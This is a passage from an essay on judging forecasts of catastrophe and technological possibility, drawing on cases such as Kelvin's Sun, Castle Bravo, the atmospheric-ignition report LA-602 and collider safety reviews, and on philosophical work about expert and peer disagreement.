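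Pickering's law and arithmetic were right, but he assumed that aeroplanes would keep the same shape. He calculated that flying at 400 miles an hour would take 30,000 horsepower. The seaplanes that reached that speed in the 1930s had less than 4,000 horsepower, because designers had made them far smoother.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected Pickering's forecast and others like it in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), he describes a "failure of nerve", in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they lead to an inescapable conclusion. In 1926, a professor named A. W. Bickerton argued that no rocket could reach the Moon, because a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive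 he could name, gives less than 1,500. No engineer can get round the conservation of energy, but it doesn't rule out the flight, because the fuel doesn't have to escape. A rocket can burn it near the ground and use the energy of many grams to lift one. Other fuels, such as kerosene with liquid oxygen, also hold more energy than nitroglycerine.

The other kind of mistake Clarke describes is a "failure of imagination", which he treats more leniently in a chapter reprinted as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). The forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't admit that they might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars were made of. Within decades astronomers were learning this from starlight with the spectroscope. Clarke faults Comte for ruling out every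 future method because he knew of none, not for failing to think of the spectroscope.

These labels are easy to apply once the outcome is known. Nearly all of Clarke's examples are people who doubted too much, and in 1926 a failure of nerve would have looked like ordinary caution. The labels are more useful for asking doubters whether they think the known facts don't lead to the conclusion or that some unknown fact will make it wrong. Bickerton took the first position, and anyone could have checked his claim in 1926.

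### Could somebody change the conditions?

Harrington's 1940 article cited a reaction that had died out in one French tank to assure readers that uranium could not explode. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg concludes from this case that a solid negative result supports safety elsewhere if nobody can change the conditions, if the result carries over smoothly to other conditions, or if what it rules out is relevant to the danger.

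Sandberg joins these conditions with "or", but the last one seems necessary in every case. Proving that something is impossible doesn't rule out a danger that doesn't depend on it. He gives the example of a proof that AI systems will always make some things up, which would not show that they are safe, since people also make things up and can be dangerous.

The first two conditions are alternatives, and uranium met neither. Engineers could deliberately change the reaction's conditions by slowing the neutrons with graphite or by making plutonium. The result also didn't carry over smoothly, because a reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.99 dies out and one with 1.01 grows, so a small improvement in the materials could reverse the outcome. A measurement well below such a threshold shows little about what happens above it.

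The stability of uranium ore was weak evidence for the same reasons. A negative result is much stronger when it follows from a law that covers every arrangement. Conservation of energy, for example, rules out any machine that produces more energy than it takes in, whatever its materials.

### How wrong can the details be?

Every forecast contains errors, so an extrapolation is stronger when only large errors would overturn its conclusion. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass of uranium-235 far too low, but they were still right that an aeroplane could carry a bomb, because aeroplanes can lift tonnes.

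J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer, had no such room. In 1941 he calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke, writing in 1962, put the right figure at very roughly one ton, and found no fault in Campbell's mathematics. The trouble lay in how a rocket's weight depends on the assumptions:

take-off weight ÷ final weight = e^(v/u)

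Here e is about 2.718, v is the total change in speed that the engines must supply, and u is the speed of the exhaust. If u is 3 kilometres a second and v is 18, the ratio is e⁶, or about 400. Doubling v squares the ratio, to about 160,000. Campbell chose a wasteful path and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket burned most of its fuel holding itself up against gravity. Both choices raise v, and because the ratio grows exponentially with v, a moderate error in v produced an absurd ratio.

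A forecast based on an exponential formula is fragile when it depends on how large the exponent is, as Campbell's did. A forecast that a chain reaction will grow is less fragile, because it requires only that the multiplication factor be safely above 1.

### Steps and routes

Most forecasts need several things to be true together. Suppose that a disaster requires seven steps, and that each has a probability of 0.9 if the steps before it have happened. The probability of all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so the disaster is slightly less likely than not even though each step is very likely. Now suppose there is a second, independent route with the same probability. The disaster is avoided only if both routes fail, which has a probability of about 0.52 × 0.52, or 0.27, so the probability of disaster rises to about 0.73.

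People are bad at both calculations. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) cites findings by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people overestimate the chance that many likely things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will. Adding details to a scenario makes the first error worse. At a forecasting congress in the early 1980s, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario required the event the first group was asked about.

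Listing only the steps in one path to an outcome lowers its estimated probability because it leaves out other paths, as Yudkowsky complained in the argument over Fermi. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Few people will give a step a probability of 1, so splitting the same story into more steps keeps lowering the product. Seven steps at 0.9 give 0.48, while fourteen give 0.23. To be consistent, the forecaster would have to raise each of the fourteen to about 0.95. People also tend to judge each step on its own, even though the success of earlier steps may be good evidence that later ones will succeed.

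Listing only the routes has the opposite effect. Seven independent routes with a probability of 0.1 each give a combined probability of 0.52, and twenty give 0.88, so someone who imagines enough routes can make a disaster look nearly certain. Real routes are seldom independent. If the two seven-step routes above share their first four steps, their combined probability is about 0.61 instead of 0.73. If every route depends on one fact, the total cannot exceed the probability of that fact. The early routes to a bomb, for example, all depended on the survival of uranium-235.

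A reassurance can also depend on all of its reasons holding, or on only one, and the two kinds can be worded almost identically. Yudkowsky warns against being told not to worry about a danger because of A, B, C, D and E when the failure of any one could be fatal. If each holds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all five hold with a probability of only 0.59. But if A to E are separate barriers, any one of which would prevent the disaster, the probability that all five fail is one in a hundred thousand.

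### Obstacles nobody has thought of

Even a careful list of steps contains only the steps somebody has thought of. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of an automatic computing machine in the early nineteenth century and spent much of his life and fortune on it, but he never finished because nobody could cut gears to the precision he needed. Anyone who extrapolated from his principles would have correctly predicted that such a machine was possible, but expected it a century too early. Drexler's assemblers are still at this stage, if they can be built at all. Such unforeseen difficulties are a general reason to lower forecasts of new technology somewhat, and especially to make them later.

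The usual reply is that engineers work around obstacles. When a difficulty stops one design, they look for another, as Szilard turned to graphite after Placzek objected to water. Clarke argued the extreme version of this, that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough. His best example is the long-range rocket. In 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, correctly worked out that such a rocket would have to be more than 90 per cent fuel and could carry only a tiny load. Once people knew that an atomic bomb weighed about five tons, anyone could calculate that delivering one to another continent would take a rocket of about 200 tons, while the German V-2 weighed only 14. The Americans virtually gave up on long-range rockets for almost five years, but the Russians built the 200-ton rocket.

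This reply is good when there are many possible designs to try and somebody is willing to pay, but Clarke's general rule is hard to test. If a possible technology never arrives, a defender can say that people didn't want it enough. The reply is also better at supporting a prediction that a technology will arrive than a prediction of when. A dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer wrote that the machine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility for ever. That was wrong, but Babbage still never had a computer.

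Unknown facts may also help a project along. The designers of an American bomb found this out in 1954.

### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo bomb, tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, got part of its energy from fusion in a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when a neutron hits it. The designers expected almost nothing from the rest, which was lithium-7, but the bomb's fast neutrons split it and produced tritium too. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and the bomb yielded 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts that at a thousand times the power of the bombs dropped on Japan. It remains the largest American nuclear explosion, according to a Defense Threat Reduction Agency history. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese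 fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The designers knew the physics well and knew the stakes were high. Their range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for uncertainty in the quantities they had considered, but the surprise came from a reaction they had left out. A range like this is reliable only if the model is right.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and his colleagues put this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

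P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. An expert's calculation supplies only P(X|A). To get P(X), one also needs the chance that the argument is sound, and the probability of the catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose a disaster is 95 per cent likely if a certain argument is sound. A reader thinks the argument has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and would put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent without it. The reader's credence should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. The table shows how the result changes with other figures. The third row is from Ord and colleagues, and the rest are invented for illustration.

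| Claim | If the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | If it is unsound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95% | 60% | 5% | 59% |
| Same warning, with other grounds for worry | 95% | 60% | 40% | 73% |
| Reassurance | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Same reassurance, about a very unlikely danger | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

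The figure for an unsound argument is the probability people would have given the disaster without that argument. Finding a flaw doesn't make the disaster impossible if the argument was a warning, or likely if it was a reassurance. This is why the last two rows differ by a factor of about 500, although the experts gave the same number and were equally trustworthy.

Doubt about the argument pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. This matters most for tiny probabilities, because a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong barely changes a forecast of 10 per cent but can far outweigh a forecast of one in a billion.

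Ord and his colleagues estimate the chance of error from several sources. A statistical model of retractions in medical journals suggested that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be withdrawn if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 per cent of drug administrations, though the calculation is simple and a life is at stake. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These figures come from medicine and biology, and physicists may well do better. Most such errors don't change the main conclusion. The formula requires the chance of a mistake big enough to reverse the conclusion, which is smaller than the chance of any mistake and harder to estimate.

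They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is one in a million. The combined estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Before the first test in July 1945, the physicists became convinced that this would not happen.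 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a secret 1946 report, LA-602.

For the fire to spread, the fusing nuclei must give the air energy faster than the air loses it. Hot electrons lose energy by radiating it, and most of this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. Konopinski and his colleagues compared the gain with the loss at each temperature, and wherever they were uncertain they chose the more dangerous assumption. They assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for the reactions they considered, and that the nuclei reacted about as readily as their size could allow.

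Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 10 million electronvolts (more than a hundred billion degrees), where losses were about 1.6 times gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and electrons in a fireball that large would lose more energy to the light passing through it.

This is a strong argument by most of the tests above. It rests on established physics, and Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the danger, so most of their errors would have made the real safety margin wider than the calculated one. The designers of Castle Bravo, by contrast, understated the danger when they treated the contribution of lithium-7 as negligible. Konopinski and his colleagues still called for more work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".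 They also could not rule out a more complicated way of burning that they had not analysed.

The argument doesn't produce a probability. Compton later reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculation had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have given such a number. LA-602 shows that the fire should not spread if its physics is right. Almost all the remaining risk is that the physics is wrong, and there was no way to calculate the chance of that. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, avoided figures when he testified to a Senate committee after the war. He called ignition of the air or sea "extremely unlikely", according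 to Time.

### The colliders

Safety reviews for particle accelerators did include figures. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They put the chance below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and his colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the physicists had estimated.

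The safety argument had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, which is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason as the absence of past extinctions. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, five years after the machine started running. They corrected the analysis using evidence on when planets formed, and arrived at a risk of less than one in a trillion a year. The experts who approved the machine had missed the flaw, though it turned out to be harmless.

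Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because all three of its arguments would have to fail for a disaster to happen. They argued first that several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would have left dangerous black holes in the Earth long ago. If it neither evaporated nor kept a charge, either it would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or black holes like it would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

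Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but Mangano once spoke of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small applies only if the arguments are right, and even a one in a billion chance that they all fail is 10³¹ times larger.

Ord and his colleagues thought the review should not settle the question. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people at risk, the probability of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the review is one in ten thousand, the probability of disaster when there is such a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low.

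A physicist could dispute their case by arguing that hardly any possible discovery about black holes would lead collider debris to consume the planet, so even if the review were flawed, the risk would stay close to the tiny figure people would have started with. Ord and his colleagues accept something like this for dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of ending the world and seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. The collider differs because physicists had proposed a mechanism. The formula can't determine how much difference that makes, so it is a matter of judgment. Three barriers that would each fail for a different reason seem a better ground for confidence than any of the numbers.

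### Kelvin's Sun

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, also had more than one argument for his estimate of the Sun's age, and he was wrong by a factor of at least 40. He started from the law that energy is conserved. The Sun pours out heat, so it must be using something up. Burning coal or any other chemical fuel would not last nearly long enough, which left gravity. A body that shrinks under its own weight heats up, as a gas does when something compresses it. Hermann von Helmholtz had proposed this source in 1854, and the energy it can release is about

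(3/5) GM²/R

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius. With modern values this is about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough to keep the Sun shining at its present rate for some 19 million years.

In 1862, Thomson concluded that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and that it was "almost certain" that it had not done so for 500 million. His estimate, reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, allowed for a denser centre that would release more energy. He later cut the figure to about 20 million years, and most physicists and astronomers accepted the theory behind it for some forty years, according to *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016). The Sun is actually about 4.6 billion years old and shines by fusing hydrogen into helium, a process that Bethe worked out in 1939.

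In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, Yudkowsky cites Kelvin's estimate as a careful one that new physics overturned, though he allows that geology had provided some contrary evidence. MacTutor's *Kelvin on the sun* goes further, arguing that nobody could have produced a correct theory before the discovery of atomic structure. That excuses Kelvin for not finding the correct theory, but he could still have been less confident in his estimate.

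Lord Kelvin had ruled out every source of the Sun's energy he could think of except one, and that kind of argument is only as reliable as the list of possible sources. He had already made this mistake once. In 1854 he concluded that meteors falling into the Sun were the only acceptable explanation and that the Sun could scarcely have shone for much more than 32,000 years. Eight years later he abandoned that theory and raised the limit about three thousandfold. Most geologists and biologists thought the Earth was at least 100 million years old, and they had reached that view without using his assumptions.

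Kelvin grew more confident because a second calculation, for the Earth, agreed with his first, for the Sun. He treated the Earth as a hot solid ball losing heat through its surface. As such a ball cools, the temperature near its surface rises less steeply with depth, so he could use the steepness to estimate how long the Earth had been cooling. This gave an age between 24 and 400 million years. The agreement was weaker support than it seemed, because a range that wide would have fitted many figures for the Sun.

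Both of Kelvin's estimates were wrong, for different reasons, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007). Many people, including Ord and his colleagues, blame the Earth estimate on his ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. But in his model, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres or so could have reached the surface in 100 million years, so adding radioactivity barely changes the answer. His real mistake was to treat the whole interior as solid. If the hot rock beneath a thin crust slowly churns, it keeps bringing up heat that can make the surface look young for billions of years.

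John Perry, Kelvin's former assistant, pointed this out in 1895. He wrote that it was hopeless to expect Kelvin to have made an error in calculation, so he questioned the assumptions. He found that with a crust 50 kilometres thick, the measurements fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Kelvin was not persuaded, partly because the tides showed the Earth to be as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock might be stiff for a day and still flow over a billion years.

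In 1904 Rutherford lectured on radioactive heat with Kelvin in the audience. He avoided an awkward moment by saying that Kelvin had limited the Earth's age provided that nobody discovered a new source of heat, and Kelvin beamed at him. But in the 1862 passage about the Sun, Kelvin made an exception for "sources now unknown to us" only when he forecast how long the sunlight would last, not when he estimated how long the Sun had already shone.

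## How much should expert disagreement lower one's confidence?

Perry found the weak point in Kelvin's estimate because he could follow the calculation. Most people who hear a warning can't check it that way and have to choose between experts on a subject they know little about. Those who can check it still have to decide what it means when equally competent people reject the same argument. Philosophers have written a good deal about both problems since about 2000.

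### Disagreeing with an equal

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and each has been right in about half of their disagreements. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than usual. Christensen thinks each should be roughly as confident of the other's answer as of their own. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, meaning that neither is more likely to be right if they disagree. The equal-weight view is that a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own.

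Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for the equal weight view with an example about horse races. Two friends judge the winner of each race, having started out thinking they are equally good at it. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident in her own verdict whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she had been right about seventy times and was much the better judge, without learning the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that she should never be more than 50 per cent confident in her own verdict when they disagree.

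Christensen argues that people should look for the most likely explanation of a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so that they don't assume they are right when comparing themselves with an opponent. In 1939 Szilard could not fairly have argued that fission must release neutrons and that Fermi was therefore mistaken to doubt it. He could have said that he had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years, while Fermi gave a figure on the spot without a calculation. Fermi could have answered that Szilard had spent those years backing the wrong elements. Christensen's rule allows both points, although they support opposite conclusions.

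Christensen and Elga make an exception for absurd answers. If one friend says that each share of the bill is $450, more than the whole bill, the other can more or less ignore that answer. Elga explains that, before the meal, the second friend would have expected to be right in any case where the first friend's answer struck her as insane. Fermi's "Nuts!" sounds like this kind of reaction. It would have been a good reason to discount Szilard only if ideas that struck Fermi as nuts had nearly always turned out to be false. The exception also doesn't apply if each person finds the other's answer absurd and neither has the better record in such disagreements.

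On the equal-weight view, Elga accepts, one's own judgment should be overwhelmed if 99 peers independently reach the opposite answer. But he thinks people have far fewer peers on difficult questions than they suppose. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann believes Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before considering abortion she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to get it right. If Ann set aside the related questions as well, she would have no basis for judging Beth, and Elga says the equal-weight view then gives no answer.

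This saves the view from making everyone agnostic about everything, but it also lets a crank with a private theory of physics decide that no physicist is a peer. Elga replies that people must still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and must defer a fair amount to anyone who differs from them only a little. If so, dissenters should defer more to experts whose views are closer to their own. Szilard and Fermi accepted the same nuclear physics and disagreed about a couple of quantities, so Szilard should have given Fermi's doubt a lot of weight. Drexler and Smalley disagreed about what enzymes can do and even about which machine they were discussing, so each had more excuse for discounting the other.

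### When one of them has the better argument

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal-weight view ignores the evidence the two people started from. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, which one person correctly adopts, while her peer misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, so the person who reasoned well has to move as far as the one who didn't. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal-weight view, it is reasonable for both to settle on 0.8 once they compare opinions. Kelly thinks an opinion is evidence in the same way the colour of litmus paper is, because it tends to go with the facts. He sees no reason why this evidence should override all the rest.

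Kelly's alternative is the total-evidence view, on which a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it. He calls the latter higher-order evidence because it bears on whether one has reasoned well. He imagines a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, taking care that they don't influence each other. They all say it is unsound. Kelly holds that she should become less certain, because she can't be sure that she isn't the one who made a mistake. But a sound proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's rejection shouldn't cancel it out. As more colleagues independently reject the proof, their opinions count for more, until the proof itself counts for hardly anything.

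On Kelly's view, a lone dissenter may stay more confident than the equal-weight view allows, but only if their argument is good. Bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning, as Kelly admits, so his view could reassure a dissenter who is wrong as well as one who is right. It still seems the better account of what people are entitled to believe, because a correct proof and a botched one surely don't deserve the same confidence after one colleague has rejected each. It is less helpful as advice to someone who doesn't know whether their own argument is good.

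Kelly's view explains why the weight of an opinion changes over time. When Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office, there was little direct evidence about neutrons from fission, so Fermi's opinion should have counted for a good deal. If Szilard's credence in a chain reaction had been 0.7, splitting the difference with Fermi's 0.1 would have lowered it to 0.4. A few weeks later both men had seen the neutrons, and their earlier opinions about that step hardly mattered.

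Philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement, which is a particular problem for the equal-weight view. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the view, so anyone who does should become less confident in it. Christensen has accepted the point, telling the interview site 3:16 AM that he was probably a bit more confident in his position than it allowed.

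### Soddy or Rutherford?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who can't rely on their own opinion and hears two experts contradict each other. He lists five things the novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and ratings by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

An essay in UnHerd describes someone who could have used such a list, an educated reader in the early 1930s who knows that Soddy thinks atomic energy could power cities or blow them up, and that Rutherford calls the hope of atomic power moonshine. The reader doesn't know enough physics to overrule either man.

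Goldman doubts that novices can judge expert arguments directly, because only experts can check most of the premises. But novices can notice whether experts answer each other's points. If one expert has a reply to every point and the other has none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, polished replies are weaker evidence, because coaching can produce them too. By this test, Rutherford would have looked more credible than Soddy in 1933. He could say that almost every proton missed, and Soddy had no method of releasing the energy. A careful reader might still have noticed that the two men hardly contradicted each other, since Rutherford accepted Soddy's claim about how much energy atoms contain and was discussing one way of releasing it.

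The number of experts on each side would also have favoured Rutherford, though the American physicists who agreed with him about the technical limits were answering reporters' questions about his speech. Credentials would have helped less, since both men had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and they had worked out together how radioactive elements decay. But Rutherford now ran a leading laboratory, while Soddy had turned much of his attention to economics. Neither man had an obvious financial interest. Rutherford had privately approached Hankey about the defence value of nuclear research, which might have interested the reader, but the reader couldn't have known of it.

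Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Rutherford had an excellent track record. In 1920 he suggested that a neutral particle like the neutron might exist, and twelve years later Chadwick found it. But his record was in predicting how nuclei behave, and the reader wanted to know how engineers would one day use them.

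Goldman's list therefore favours Rutherford, and a reader who followed it would have thought atomic power unlikely. According to the UnHerd essay, the reader should have been significantly uncertain, and a bit scared. The two conclusions are compatible as long as uncertainty doesn't mean even odds. A disagreement between two eminent people doesn't make the odds even, because you can find an eminent person on each side of most questions. People now remember the disagreement between Rutherford and Soddy partly because Soddy turned out to be right.

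The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne makes a better case for uncertainty. According to a review of his book *Knowing Our Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that amateurs can easily find evidence that they are poor judges of which expert to trust, and should lower their confidence accordingly. The reader in 1933 could have leaned towards Rutherford while doubting their own ability to choose between experts.

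### Ten doubters or one?

Novices are tempted to count the experts on each side. Goldman shows why this can mislead, using the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose an expert called X doubts a warning, and then a second expert, Y, doubts it too. The likelihood ratio of the two doubts together, against the warning, is

[P(X doubts | false) / P(X doubts | true)] × [P(Y doubts | X doubts, false) / P(Y doubts | X doubts, true)]

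where "true" and "false" refer to the warning. If Y copies X every time, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's doubt adds nothing. The same happens if Y copies X only 80 per cent of the time, provided that Y is as likely to do so when the warning is true as when it is false, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Y's doubt counts only if Y had some chance of noticing that X was wrong.

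Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.8 in a warning, or odds of 4 to 1, and ten experts doubt it. Each expert's doubt, taken alone, is 1.5 times as probable if the warning is false as if it is true.

| How the ten reached their view | Combined ratio against the warning | Credence falls from 0.80 to |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1 | 0.06 |
| In three groups, each repeating its own leader | 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1 | 0.54 |
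| All repeating one person's reason | 1.5 to 1 | 0.73 |

The ten experts could give identical answers to a poll in all three cases. The calculation applies equally to ten people who sign a warning.

In most real groups, people's opinions are neither fully independent nor simply copied from one another. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation almost all accepted a distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is. Those trained at Harvard, where the leading philosopher rejected the distinction, mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Kelly adds that a student who follows a better teacher may well be right more often than one who thinks alone, but the student's agreement isn't a second piece of evidence.

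Experts can be independent without running their own experiments. Goldman also counts someone as independent if they hear another expert's reasons, think of objections that expert never considered, answer them and only then agree. The immunologists and ecologists whom Relman asked to find a flaw in the argument about mirror bacteria were independent in this sense, though they all started from the same argument. Even when experts do share one reason, it may be a very good one. If ten physicists in 1939 had repeated Placzek's objection to water, the tenth would have added nothing to the first, but the objection was correct. In such cases the reason itself needs examining, and the number of people who hold it is irrelevant.

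### Epistemic modesty

If people rarely have good grounds for thinking themselves better judges than the experts, perhaps they should adopt the experts' view. Gregory Lewis defended this position, known as epistemic modesty, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He recommends giving little weight to one's own opinion and deferring to an idealised consensus of experts, which may differ from what most of them say. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, Yudkowsky argued that an outsider can sometimes see that an institution will get things wrong because of its incentives. His main example was the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought had been far too tight for years, at an enormous cost to the country, while its officials gained nothing personally by correcting it.

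In the discussion under his essay, Lewis reduced the disagreement to two claims that Yudkowsky needs to establish. The first is that there are a fair number of cases in which the recognized experts are so badly placed to find the truth that a reasonable outsider would do better. The second is that the outsider can reliably identify those cases. The second claim is harder to establish, because cranks also think they have found a field where they can do better than the experts.

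Lewis examined the record of Yudkowsky and the "rationalist" community around him, and credited them with one big success, over AI, and little else. He thought the book's two examples were weak, because Yudkowsky had taken the argument about the Bank of Japan from a recognized authority, and the other example was a medical treatment tried on one person. If Lewis is right about the Bank, Yudkowsky was a novice choosing well between experts, which is Goldman's problem, more than an outsider beating them. One commenter thought the group's record was strong and counted it as evidence against modesty. Neither Lewis nor the commenter had a list of cases chosen in advance, so the argument over the record was inconclusive.

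Yudkowsky's best reply doesn't depend on his record. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he asks of any rule of reasoning whether it would doom the planet if a real catastrophe were on its way, and he throws out the rules that would. If everyone who discovers a danger defers to experts who haven't discovered it yet, the danger goes unattended. He thinks that a Szilard who believed chain reactions were a tiny possibility would have gone off to invent better refrigerators. (Szilard had in fact designed refrigerators with Einstein in the 1920s.)

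Lewis replies that people can act as if their own view is right, and do the work to find out, while believing what the experts believe. Yudkowsky doubts that people can keep this up. Szilard's history suggests that they sometimes can, since he pursued the chain reaction for years while describing it to the British government as a small possibility. Fermi gave it ten per cent and still ran the experiments. But he also left to study cosmic rays in the summer of 1939, when Szilard was working on graphite, so his low credence may have done some harm. Yudkowsky's test is also about how people will behave, and it doesn't show that the experts are wrong. A rule that leads people to neglect a real danger could still give them the most accurate credences available.

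Lewis recognizes that if everyone follows his advice, experts' opinions become less independent. In his example, Adam's own credence in a claim is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice takes account of Adam's view and moves to 0.6. Charlie, who also starts at 0.4, then asks them both and averages their answers with his own view. The average of their three original views is 0.53, but Charlie gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 0.6, because he has counted Adam's view one and a half times. Lewis suggests that people keep two credences, one based on their own assessment and one that also takes account of other people's views, and that the first is usually more useful to publish.

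One reader simulated the effect with a crowd that guesses a cow's weight one person at a time, each mixing their own observation with the average so far. Individuals did best when they gave the crowd's average about 78 per cent of the weight, but the more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it suggests that a profession could gain from members who publish dissenting impressions, even if each of them would be wise to bet on the consensus.

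### Szilard or a failed prophet?

Arguments for deferring to experts or dissenting from them often rest on what kind of person the dissenter is. Admirers compare a lone warner with Szilard, while critics compare the same warner with Ehrlich or with everyone who has announced the end of the world. This raises the reference class problem, as Szilard's chain reaction did, because the base rate depends on the class and the figures don't determine which class to use.

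Suppose that of 1,000 people who announced that a new technology would bring catastrophe, 20 were right, and that of 50 physicists who predicted a new effect from accepted theory, 30 were right. I invented these figures because nobody has the real ones. Szilard belonged to both classes in 1939, so his chance of being right was 2 per cent judged by the first class and 60 per cent judged by the second. Counting only people who belong to both classes may not help, because there may be only two or three of them, too few to give a useful rate.

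It is better to use the broad class only for the prior odds and treat everything else as evidence. Twenty in a thousand is odds of 1 to 49. If true warners are ten times as likely as false ones to be physicists arguing from accepted theory, the odds become 10 to 49, or 17 per cent. If competent colleagues have also searched for an error and found none, and that is five times as likely when the warning is true, the odds become about even. People will disagree about the ten and the five, and there is hardly any data to settle it, but stating the numbers shows them where they disagree.

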